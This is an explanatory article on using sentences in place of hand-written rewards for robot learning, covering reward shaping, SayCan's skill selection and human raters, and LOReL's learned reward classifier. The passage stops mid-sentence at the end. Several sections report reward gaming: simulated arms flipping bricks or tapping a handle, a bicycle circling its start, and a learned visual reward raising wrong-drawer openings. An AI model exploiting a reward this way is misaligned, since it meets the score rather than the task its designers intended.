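# Text as the reward for robots: how task descriptions replace hand-designed rewards, what data they need, and why they transfer poorly between robots

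## Rewards, reward shaping and what a sentence can replace

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program tries something, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For most robot tasks, an engineer has to write a formula that turns sensor readings into this reward. A text reward replaces the formula with a sentence, such as "open the left drawer", and a person or a trained model scores the robot's behaviour by how well it matches the sentence. Text rewards are appealing mostly because a sentence is much easier to write than a good reward formula.

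### The basic terms, on one drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open one drawer of a cabinet that has a left and a right drawer. At every step its controller is in some state s, which is the situation as far as the controller can distinguish it from others, for example by a camera image and the joint angles. The controller issues an action a, such as a velocity for each joint. The world then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the robot receives a reward R(s, a). The robot doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance, so it learns by trial and error. The policy π(a | s) is the rule for picking actions, and gives the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one attempt, from the starting pose until the drawer is open or time runs out. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues,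 2024), a survey of robots that take instructions in language, describes it in much the same terms.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts as about 3.7.

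A value function estimates this sum from a given point onward. V(s) is the expected total from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in that state. An arm gripping the left handle and an arm folded in its starting pose have both received no reward yet, but the first state has a much higher value because success is close.

### Sparse rewards, and why they are hard to learn from

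The simplest and most faithful reward for opening the left drawer is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one on a physical robot. A strip of red tape marks the second drawer in a plastic stack, and a separate camera triggers the reward only when that drawer is fully open, so the robot earns nothing for opening it halfway or for opening a different drawer.

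An untrained robot almost never earns such a reward. Suppose random motion finds the handle in one episode out of 50, closes the gripper properly in one out of 50 of those, and pulls in the right direction in one out of 50 of those. The robot would then succeed once in 125,000 episodes, which is about two weeks of continuous operation at ten seconds per episode. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm can't tell better attempts from worse ones.

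Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When rewarded only for completing the task, the arm could learn to grasp a brick or to stack one already in its gripper, but it never learned to do both in sequence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives a more extreme example from the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is easy to detect but so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal.

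The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. A dense reward is one that gives information at most steps. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. With only a bonus for grasping, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the bonus for reaching made it learn to grasp much faster, but it learned nothing further. The arm learned the whole task only when they also added a reward that rose smoothly as it carried the held brick closer to the other one.

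In the same experiments, the plain completion reward was enough without shaping when episodes began at points along an already successful run, so that the arm often started near the goal. But this setup requires a demonstrator or a working controller, and engineers still write a great deal of shaping by hand. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) rewards a simulated robot for approaching a drawer's handle, then for the fraction by which the drawer is open, then gives 5 for success. *HANDFUL* (2026) uses seven weighted terms for a robot hand that pulls a drawer while holding another object. Both keep the reward for reaching the handle fixed once the drawer starts to move, because otherwise it would compete with the reward for pulling. According to *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025), rewards are even harder to design for multi-fingered hands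 because contacts and object shapes vary so much.

### Twenty taps on a handle

Shaping can also lead a robot to learn the wrong behavior. Suppose opening the left drawer gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and an engineer adds 1 for each touch of the handle to guide the robot. Without discounting, a robot that takes hold of the handle and pulls the drawer open gets 11, while one that taps the handle twenty times without opening the drawer gets 20. Tapping is also far easier to discover by chance, and opening the drawer prevents the robot from collecting more rewards for taps.

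Popov and colleagues saw almost exactly this. In one version of their reward, the arm held on to the first brick and did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In another, the arm flipped the brick over, because the formula measured the brick's height at the wrong reference point and so counted flipping as lifting.

An older example is a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of rewarding the rider for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

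The missing charge for going back is what Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. Then let the added reward for moving from s to s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the drawer, let Φ be 1 while the gripper touches the handle and 0 otherwise, and take γ = 1. Touching the handle adds 1 − 0 = +1 to the reward and letting go adds 0 − 1 = −1, so a tap now adds nothing overall, however many times the robot repeats it. The last column below also sets the potential Φ to 0 once the episode ends.

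| What the robot does | Total with 1 per touch | Total with the potential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the handle once and opens the drawer | 11 | 10 |
| Taps twenty times, never opens it | 20 | 0 |
| Touches it twenty times, opens it on the last | 30 | 10 |

The cancellation works for any potential. Over a whole episode, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, so with γ = 1 only the last potential minus the first remains. With γ below 1, a touch and its release still cancel exactly, because the discount on the later step matches the γ in the formula. Shaping lowers the best achievable Q(s, a) by Φ(s), the same amount for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy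 earn the most reward.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the guarantee fails when episodes can end in different states with different potentials. Suppose the engineer had set Φ to 15 for touching the handle and 0 for an open drawer. A robot that keeps touching the handle until time runs out would keep the 15, while one that opens the drawer would end with 10. Setting the potential of the final state to zero, even when the episode ends because time ran out, removes the 15.

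The rule leaves the choice of potential open. The ideal potential is the best policy's value function, but finding it would mean having already solved the task. A rough estimate of progress, such as a learned progress score, is a practical substitute. The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the policy learns. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) report in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that methods which leave the best policy unchanged often do worse in practice than training on the hand-designed reward. They propose training two policies side by side, one of them on the shaping reward alone, and raising the weight of the true task reward whenever the main policy falls behind the other at the actual task. In their tests, this made even rewards written by non-experts usable.

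### How people actually write rewards

People mostly design rewards by trial and error. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. They then watched 30 people with training in the field write rewards for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food and water in different corners, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

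Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one for every placement of food and water. The most common cause was ranking the four situations from worst to best and assigning numbers accordingly, which 83% did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. An agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so under these numbers it does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, staying hungry and collecting 0.3 a step, which is the same kind of mistake as in the handle-tapping example. Shaping was added by 97% of participants, although every algorithm on offer could have learned from the plain sparse reward.

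The participants were mostly graduate students who had an hour to work on one toy problem, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. But choosing four numbers for a tiny grid is much easier than weighting seven terms for a robot hand. The study also found that a reward that works with one learning algorithm or discount factor often fails with another, so an engineer who changes the algorithm may have to redesign the reward.

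### From a sentence to a number

Describing a task in a sentence spares the engineer from weighting reward terms. But learning algorithms use numerical rewards, so for software to do the scoring, the words must first be converted into numbers.

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Yao and colleagues trace the main steps in the development of embeddings. Word2vec, from 2013, learned one vector per word. BERT, from 2019, computes vectors in context, so "left" gets different vectors in "the left drawer" and "she left early". Models like BERT split a sentence into words or word fragments, look up a starting vector for each, and pass these vectors through a network that adds information from the surrounding words. Combining the results gives one vector for the sentence, typically several hundred numbers long, which another network can take as input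 just as it takes joint angles.

CLIP, from 2021, went a step further and learned vectors for images and for text in a common space. Its training pushes the vector of a picture towards the vector of its own caption and away from the captions of other pictures. Afterwards one can measure how well an image u fits a sentence v by the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Comparing the robot's camera image with "open the left drawer" therefore gives a number that could serve as a reward, though it may not be a good one. "Open the left drawer" and "open the right drawer" differ by one word, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that training on a learned visual reward increased wrong-drawer openings as well as successes.

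CLIP is an early vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images or video together with text. Many later VLMs also generate text, so a user can give them a picture of a drawer and ask whether it is open.

### An instruction for the policy, or for the reward

An instruction ℓ can enter a robot's training in two places that are easy to confuse. It can be an input to the policy, π(a | s, ℓ), where it helps choose the action, and to a text reward, R(s, a, ℓ), where it helps score what happened. Yao and colleagues organize their survey around this difference, covering "language as a policy condition" and "language for state evaluation" in separate chapters.

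A robot can learn to follow instructions without any reward. In behavioural cloning, people steer the robot through many tasks and label each recording with a sentence, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action given the image and the sentence. A text reward can also train a policy that never receives the sentence, if that policy only ever opens the left drawer. When a single policy learns many tasks from text rewards, both the policy and the scorer need the sentence, the policy to select which drawer to open and the scorer to check that the robot opened the right one.

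A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, usually built on a VLM, that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. Because a VLA reads text so fluently, it is even easier to confuse the instruction it follows with the reward that trained it. *Beyond Imitation* trained two VLAs without taking the reward from text. It used the hand-written drawer reward described above for OpenVLA, which is openly available, and a sparse success signal for π₀.₅.

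So a sentence can state the goal, and with a suitable scorer it can also replace some of the shaping. Two problems remain. First, the scorer can learn which pixels "left drawer" refers to only from data, such as captioned web images, robot recordings with descriptions or people's judgments. Second, the robot must still learn its own actions, because even a perfect score for an open drawer doesn't specify joint velocities. Popov and colleagues had a carefully shaped reward and the exact position of both bricks, and their simulated arm still needed up to 10 million steps of practice. A different arm also needs different joint velocities, and some researchers try to get around this by planning in video instead of in any one robot's states and actions.

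## SayCan: sentences as skill labels and human-judged rewards

The most direct way to get a reward from a sentence is to show people a video of the robot and ask whether it did what the sentence describes. The best-known early example is SayCan, Google's kitchen robot system, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). A user can make a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model picks a series of short skills, such as finding a sponge and picking it up, and the robot carries them out one by one.

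SayCan rewards the robot for completing each short skill, not for fulfilling the user's whole request. "Pick up the sponge" is the label of one skill, and each training episode for it ends with a reward of 1 if the robot did what the label describes and 0 otherwise. The request about the spill arrives only after training. It goes to the language model, where it affects which skill runs next, and the skills' policies and value functions never receive it. People also judged whether the robot had fulfilled whole requests, but those judgments served only to evaluate the finished system.

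### Choosing the next skill

A language model alone is a poor guide for a robot because it has no information about what the robot can do. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that GPT-3 responded to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, and that another language model, FLAN, apologised for the spill.

SayCan therefore has the model score the labels of all available skills instead of writing freely. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and so to any given phrase. SayCan uses this to compute how probable each label is as the next step in a reply to the request. The model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Its prompt contained 17 sample requests, each with a solution written as a numbered list of skills.

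PaLM's probability depends only on text, so it is the same whether the sponge lies in front of the robot or in another room. SayCan multiplies it by an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. With i for the request, ℓ for a skill's label and s for the state, the rule is

p(skill advances the request | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", which is enough to find the skill with the largest probability. The product assumes that a skill that succeeds advances the request with probability p(ℓ | i), and that a skill that fails doesn't advance it. This slightly overrates risky skills, since a failed grasp can knock the sponge to the floor and leave the robot worse off.

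SayCan runs the skill with the highest product, appends its label to the reply, and scores all the skills again from the new state. It stops when "done", which is scored like any other skill, has the highest product.

Here is how this could work for the spilled drink. The probabilities are invented, except that Ahn and colleagues fixed the chance of success at 0.1 for "done" and at 1 for putting something down.

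| Situation | Skill label | Useful (language model) | Will succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| | **find a sponge** | 0.40 | 0.95 | **0.380** |
| | pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Standing at the sponge | **pick up the sponge** | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.720** |
| | bring it to you | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Holding the sponge | **bring it to you** | 0.85 | 0.95 | **0.808** |
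| | put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Back with the user | **done** | 0.85 | 0.10 | **0.085** |
| | put down the sponge | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would begin by trying to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The fixed numbers have a large effect in the last two rows, where the robot chooses "done" only if the language model rates it more than ten times as probable as putting the sponge down. In the actual test, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and stopped.

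### Why a value function can give the chance of success

Robotics researchers call the estimated chance of success an affordance, after the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what a situation allows someone to do. SayCan learns affordances by training a value function on the sparse reward for each label.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards in an episode then add up to 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value function is the expected total, so

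V(s) = 1 × P(success | s) + 0 × P(failure | s) = P(success | s)

A value of 0.8 for "pick up the sponge" means eight out of ten attempts from the current state would succeed. The label is an input to the value function, so a single network can output a different value for each skill.

A value can be read as a probability of success only if the reward is 0 or 1. If the robot also earned 0.25 for touching the sponge, a value of 0.25 could mean a certain touch with no chance of a grasp, or a less likely touch with some chance of a grasp. Discounting also undermines this reading, because the value then depends on how soon success comes as well as how likely it is. *Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) later trained a value function for a similar robot and also read its values as probabilities of success, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.98. A grasp that is certain to succeed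 on the tenth step is then worth 0.83, while one that is equally certain but takes fifty steps is worth 0.37.

SayCan's values for picking up objects are best read as ratings of how favourable a situation is for grasping, rather than as exact probabilities of success. The raw values ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded. Ahn and colleagues rescaled this range to run from 0 to 1, so that a raw value of 0.35 became 0.5, and they chose the endpoints empirically. The values also came from a different policy than the one that moved the robot. Reinforcement learning in simulation produced the value function, while the arm ran a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which succeeded more often.

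### Three raters and a video

To decide whether an episode should get a reward of 1, three people read the instruction and watched a video of the robot. If at least two agreed that the robot had accomplished the skill, the episode counted as a success. Voting removes many careless mistakes. If each rater were wrong in 10% of videos, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. Voting doesn't help when the gripper hides the object from the camera and all three raters make the same mistake.

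This is the simplest form of text reward. Nobody had to define "pick up" in terms of finger positions and heights. Ahn and colleagues present the ratings as the reward for the skills in general, but they trained the value functions on simulated episodes and don't say separately how those were scored. A short program could have scored them, since a simulator has the exact position of every object. On the real robots, the policies learned by imitation, and success labels were used to select which of the robots' own attempts to imitate.

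The raters also judged episodes on criteria that the instruction didn't state. They marked an episode as unsafe if the robot collided with its surroundings, undesirable if it disturbed objects unrelated to the skill, and infeasible if the skill was impossible or already accomplished. Any of these marks removed the episode from the imitation data.

These extra questions show how much a short instruction leaves unstated. "Pick up the apple" doesn't rule out hitting the counter or sweeping a can onto the floor, and a rater who judged only whether the apple left the counter would count the attempt as a success even if either happened. A robot told to open a drawer that is already open can do nothing and still end the episode with the drawer open. A person fills in these conditions from common sense, but whoever designs the reward has to think of them and ask raters about them.

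Deleting the bad episodes works for imitation because the policy copies only the episodes that remain. It would help much less with a policy that learns by trial and error from the same 0-or-1 reward. That policy keeps producing new collisions, and training discourages them only if they lower the reward.

### What the skills cost

Collecting the robot data took much more work than writing the labels. Over 11 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day. The robots also ran learned policies on their own for 276,000 episodes, but only 12,000 of these, about one in 23, entered the training data as usable successes. If three raters watched every autonomous episode, those episodes alone required more than 800,000 viewings.

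Training the value functions took another large effort, this time in simulation. A pool of 3,000 CPU workers collected episodes and another 3,000 computed the target values, while 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips updated the network for about 100 hours. The imitation policy needed 27 hours on the same number of chips. An untrained policy would almost never have earned the sparse reward, so the team supplied the first successes through simulated demonstrations. They also ran the simulated images through RetinaGAN, a network that makes them look more like real camera images.

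The main test used few of the learned skills. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills covering 17 objects, but left out drawer opening because it wasn't reliable enough, and knocking objects over because long tasks rarely call for it. For the rest, they combined learned skills with conventional robotics.

| Skill | What moved the robot | Source of the success estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Learned imitation policy | Learned value function, rescaled |
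| Go to a place, find an object | Navigation planner with known coordinates | Distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 metres |
| Put down an object | Scripted motion | Fixed at 1 |
| Done | Nothing | Fixed at 0.1 |

For "find a sponge", the robot drove to a stored location instead of searching. The estimate for driving used a scale of 100 metres, so it stayed close to 1 anywhere in a kitchen. A value function trained on a text reward therefore affected the choice of skill only through its estimates for picking things up.

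### 101 requests in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests, in a mock kitchen where the robot's skills had been trained and in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged whether each plan would fulfil the request if every chosen skill worked, and separately whether the robot's behaviour had fulfilled it. Each judgement again required two of the three raters to agree.

| Kind of request | Number | Mock kitchen: planned | Mock kitchen: executed | Real kitchen: planned | Real kitchen: executed |
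|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill in everyday words | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Vague verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Different starting situations | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
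| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Most groups had 15 requests, so a single request changes a figure by about seven points, and only the large differences mean much. Overall, though, moving to the real kitchen barely affected planning but lowered execution success by 14 points. The contrast is clearest for requests with every step spelled out, where the plans were just as good in both kitchens but execution success fell from 87% to 47%.

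When SayCan ran without the value functions and other success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on requests with different starting situations. For example, the robot may be asked to put a can on the far counter when it is already holding the can. A model given only the request can't determine which steps remain.

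Another version, which let PaLM write its plan freely and then replaced each step with the skill label whose embedding was closest, reached 74%. The full method scored 10 points higher, a difference of about ten requests. Ichter and Hausman's statement that grounding halves the errors refers to the comparison with a weaker version, which reached 67%.

Removing the language model hurt performance even more. When Ahn and colleagues gave the whole request directly to the imitation policy, it fulfilled none of the 101 requests. Replacing each request with the closest known command or sequence of commands raised the success rate to 9%, and all the successes were on requests for a single skill. With FLAN in place of PaLM, the system planned 70% of the requests correctly and executed 61%.

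The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the success estimates caused the other 35%. PaLM often chose "done" too early, for instance after the robot had brought only one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests containing negations, such as one for a snack that isn't an apple, but it handled these better when it wrote a short explanation before scoring the skills.

Chebotar and colleagues later tested the learned success estimates. When SayCan's simulator-trained value function rated a skill as feasible, it was right 61% of the time, and it recognised 68% of the feasible skills. Their own value function, trained on real robot data, reached 76% and 89%. Much of its precision came from relabelling recorded episodes with the instruction for a randomly chosen other task and setting the reward to 0. Without these mismatched pairs, precision was 58%. If successful episodes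 appear in training mostly with their correct labels, a value function can learn to predict success largely without using the label.

On long SayCan-style tasks, replacing both the value function and the controller raised the planning success rate from 87% to 93% and the execution success rate from 67% to 93%. Because both changed at once, the gain in execution can't be attributed entirely to better value estimates.

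SayCan also had no explicit check on whether a skill had worked. It added the skill's label to the reply and chose the next one. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper on the way, the estimate for "bring it to you" would stay high because it depended only on distance. The robot could then arrive with nothing in its hand. Ahn and colleagues call this a limitation and point to *Inner Monologue*, a follow-up system that feeds the output of success detectors back to the language model.

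### Adding a drawer

In a separate test, Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing a drawer and for moving objects in and out. This required new labels, a few sample plans in the prompt and a success estimate for each skill. Over 21 runs, SayCan planned every request correctly, and the robot completed 33% of them. The robot hid a soft drink in the drawer in 83% of attempts, restocked one can in 17%, and never restocked two. In most failures, it didn't open the drawer wide enough to put anything in or didn't close it completely.

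The success estimate was a hand-written rule that rated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. A well-trained value function would have given low values to skills that fail this often. This might have steered the robot towards another plan, if there was one, but it wouldn't have made the robot better at opening drawers. Ahn and colleagues call the range and reliability of the skills the system's main bottleneck.

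### What works only on this robot

The robot had an arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper and a wheeled base. Much of SayCan depends on that body and its action space:

- The policies output a position and orientation for the gripper (six numbers), a command to open or close it, a change in the base's position and heading, and a signal to end the episode.
- The value function takes an action of this robot as an input along with the image and the label, so it scores commands that another robot may not have.
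- The demonstrations record how operators moved this arm, and the images come from this robot's camera.
- The range of 0.2 to 0.5 used for rescaling belongs to one trained value function.
- The scripted motion for putting things down starts from a fixed pose of this arm.

PaLM's scores, the selection rule and the raters' question contain no robot commands, so they could be used unchanged on another robot, though the list of labels would have to match what that robot can do. For example, Ahn and colleagues' open-source version uses the same selection rule on a simulated UR5, an industrial arm, to sort blocks into bowls. They needed a different policy for the arm, and because that policy had no value function, they used an object detector to estimate what was possible. Other systems also have difficulty moving skills between action spaces.

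### After the fixed list of skills

By 2025, leading systems had a model write the next step as free text instead of choosing it from a list. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a VLM takes the camera images and the user's request and writes a short command for a VLA. It writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user says something like "that's not trash". To train it, Shi, Ichter and colleagues cut demonstrations into labelled pieces of one to three seconds, then used another VLM to generate requests that each label would sensibly answer.

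Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, several of whom had worked on SayCan, put both levels into one model. With o for the robot's observation, ℓ for the overall request and ℓ̂ for the subtask that the model writes, they split the policy as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then chooses actions from the subtask alone, without the original request. SayCan's formula multiplied two scores to compare ready-made options, whereas this model's formula describes generating text and then actions, with no separate estimate of success. The subtask model takes the scene as input, so it has to learn from training examples which steps make sense there. The model learns its actions by imitation, so the sentences serve as instructions, not rewards. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms over 10 to 15 minutes in homes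 absent from its training data.

Google's successor to SayCan again judges success explicitly, this time while the robot works. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model sends freely worded instructions to a VLA and decides from camera images when each step is complete. In tests on long tasks, 9% of subtasks failed because of a wrong plan or instruction, 4% because the system ended a step too early or too late, and 9% because the VLA couldn't carry out the step. When an off-the-shelf Gemini model did the planning, planning failures rose to 25.5%. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division of labour in the current version, which corrects failed steps and can control a whole humanoid.

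Some robots still use fixed lists of skills. The home robot in *Pixel* (2026) has Gemini 3.5 Flash choose from a library of skills with fixed instructions, and it rejects the entire request if any part matches no skill. Each skill has written criteria for judging from the camera whether it is complete. For tidying the couch, both pillows must be fully visible, upright and neatly arranged, and driving to the couch doesn't count as tidying it.

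## Learning a reward from robot recordings described in words

SayCan's raters had to watch every episode they scored, so their work grew with the amount of practice. It takes less work to have people describe a fixed set of recordings once and train a model on the descriptions, because the model can then score any number of new attempts. LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) did this for a real robot arm in 2021. Several earlier papers, mostly about games and simulations, included parts of this approach.

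### Language rewards before LOReL

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, learned a reward from finished states alone. Their agent moves coloured blocks around a small grid to follow instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The data pair instructions with pictures of grids that satisfy them, but don't show how the blocks got there. A reward model learns to distinguish these pictures from the states the agent reaches while attempting the instruction. The agent gets no reward from the environment, only a reward of 1 at every step where the model rates its state as more likely than not to be a goal state.

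As the agent improves, it reaches more goal states, but training still treats them as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of the agent's states that the model scored highest and used only the rest as negative examples. The agent then succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, almost as often as the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward. But even in this very simple world, the best results took more than 100,000 example pairs. With 8,000 pairs, the agent succeeded only 60% of the time.

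*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) paired each command with ten demonstrations. The commands told an agent in a simulated house to do things like go to a cup or move a pan to the living room. The paper used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The algorithm guesses a reward and computes the best behaviour under it. It then raises the reward in places the demonstrator visited more often than that behaviour does, lowers it in places the demonstrator visited less often, and repeats. The learner never receives the true reward, although a program used that reward to generate the demonstrations. Computing the best behaviour requires a complete model of each training house.

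In new houses, an exact planner using the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, while a policy cloned from optimal behaviour completed 8.5%. However, the planner had a model of the new house, which the cloned policy lacked. An agent that had to learn from the same reward by trial and error completed only 8.0%. Using a reward model trained directly on the true rewards raised this to just 9.2%, because random exploration rarely reached the goal, a common problem with sparse rewards.

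Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the environment's reward and used language to speed up learning. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a set position, plus a shaping bonus for following an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". Crowd workers wrote 6,870 descriptions of three-second clips, and a network learned to predict whether a description matched the actions in a clip. The network's probability of a match minus its probability of a mismatch served as the potential Φ in Ng and colleagues' shaping rule, so the bonus didn't change which policy was best. Averaged over 15 tasks, the agent completed 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 without language. But the network's only input from a clip was how often the player had used each of the game's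 18 actions, so it could connect "down" with the down action but couldn't locate a ladder, and it wouldn't work for a machine with different commands.

In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) replaced the action counts with video of a simulated robot arm that pressed buttons, turned taps and opened windows. They paired 1,300 videos with 520 crowd-written descriptions. For negative examples, they paired a video with a wrong description, where possible one of a task for another object on the same table. A randomly chosen wrong description would usually name an object missing from the scene, so the network could learn to check only whether the object was there.

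PixL2R's output was again added as a bonus to the environment's reward. In 16 scenes that were hard to learn from a sparse reward, adding it to a hand-designed dense reward raised the average number of successful episodes from 79 to 127. Ignoring word order did not hurt performance, because words like "green" and "button" were enough to identify the task. The whole gain disappeared when the order of the video frames was ignored, because the network then had no information about which way the arm was moving. The training target rose evenly from 0 at the start of a matching video to 1 at the end, and Yao and colleagues consider this a rigid measure of progress.

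### Describing a recording after the fact

One way to collect sentences paired with behaviour is to write an instruction and have someone demonstrate it. In hindsight annotation, the robot acts first, and a person then watches the recording and writes an instruction that the robot's behaviour would have fulfilled.

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, added written instructions to recordings of a simulated arm that operators had steered around a table without a set task. Annotators watched short clips, less than 1% of the data, and for each wrote an instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. For the rest, the last frame of each clip served as the goal, and a single policy learned from both kinds of goal. The sentences served as instructions for imitation, not as a reward, so the operators' movements had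 to be worth copying.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, introduced LOReL, which used hindsight annotation to learn a reward and could therefore use much worse recordings. Their 3,000 robot episodes came from another project, whose robot was still learning by trial and error and often achieved nothing. (The survey by Yao and colleagues incorrectly describes LOReL's data as expert demonstrations.)

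Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote two descriptions per episode, 6,000 in all, with 1,699 different wordings. They were told to write a command that the robot had completed. If it reached for a marker but failed to pick it up, they were to write something like "reach to the marker", so a failed grasp could become a correct example of reaching. Nair and colleagues then removed episodes in which the robot did nothing or the worker couldn't tell what it was doing, which left about 1,600.

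### Two images and a sentence

LOReL's reward is a classifier R(s₀, s, ℓ). It takes the first image of the episode s₀, the current image s and the instruction ℓ, and estimates the probability that the change from the first image to the current one fulfils the instruction. The first image is necessary because many instructions describe a change, such as opening a drawer, and the current image alone doesn't show whether the drawer was already open at the start.

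One network turns the two images, each 64 by 64 pixels, into a vector. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, turns the sentence into another vector and stays fixed during training. Further layers combine the two vectors into the score. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −E₊[log R(s₀, s, ℓ)] − E₋[log(1 − R(s₀, s, ℓ))]

where E₊ is the average over positive examples, in which the images match the instruction, and E₋ is the average over negative ones. A positive example with a score of 0.9 adds only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. For negative examples it is the other way round.

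The safest positive example is an episode's first and last images together with its description, but that gives only one pair of images per episode. For the real robot, Nair and colleagues therefore accepted any pair with one image from the first quarter of the episode and one from the last, which gives well over a hundred pairs in a 50-step episode. Some of these pairs are wrongly labeled as positive, for instance when the drawer opens only in the last few steps and the later image comes from before then.

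There are two kinds of negative examples. For the instruction "open the left drawer", they are:

- images from an episode with a different description, such as one in which the robot moves a stapler
- images from an episode that does show the left drawer opening, but in reverse order, so that the drawer appears to close.

The first kind teaches the classifier what the words refer to. The second kind has the same drawer, arm and background as the positive example, so the classifier can distinguish the two examples only by the direction of the change.

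Both kinds of negative example also produce some wrong labels. The two most common descriptions in the robot data, "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", mean the same thing, but an episode with one description can be used as a negative example for the other. Reversing the images doesn't produce a valid negative for "move the stapler", because the stapler still moves when the images are reversed. Nair and colleagues found that the classifier learned a useful reward despite the noisy negatives.

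### From a score to a movement

The classifier can score an outcome, but the robot still needs a way to choose its commands. The score could serve as the reward for training a policy. Nair and colleagues instead used it for planning with a learned video model, a network that takes the current image and a sequence of robot commands and predicts the images that will follow. In simulation, the planner does the following:

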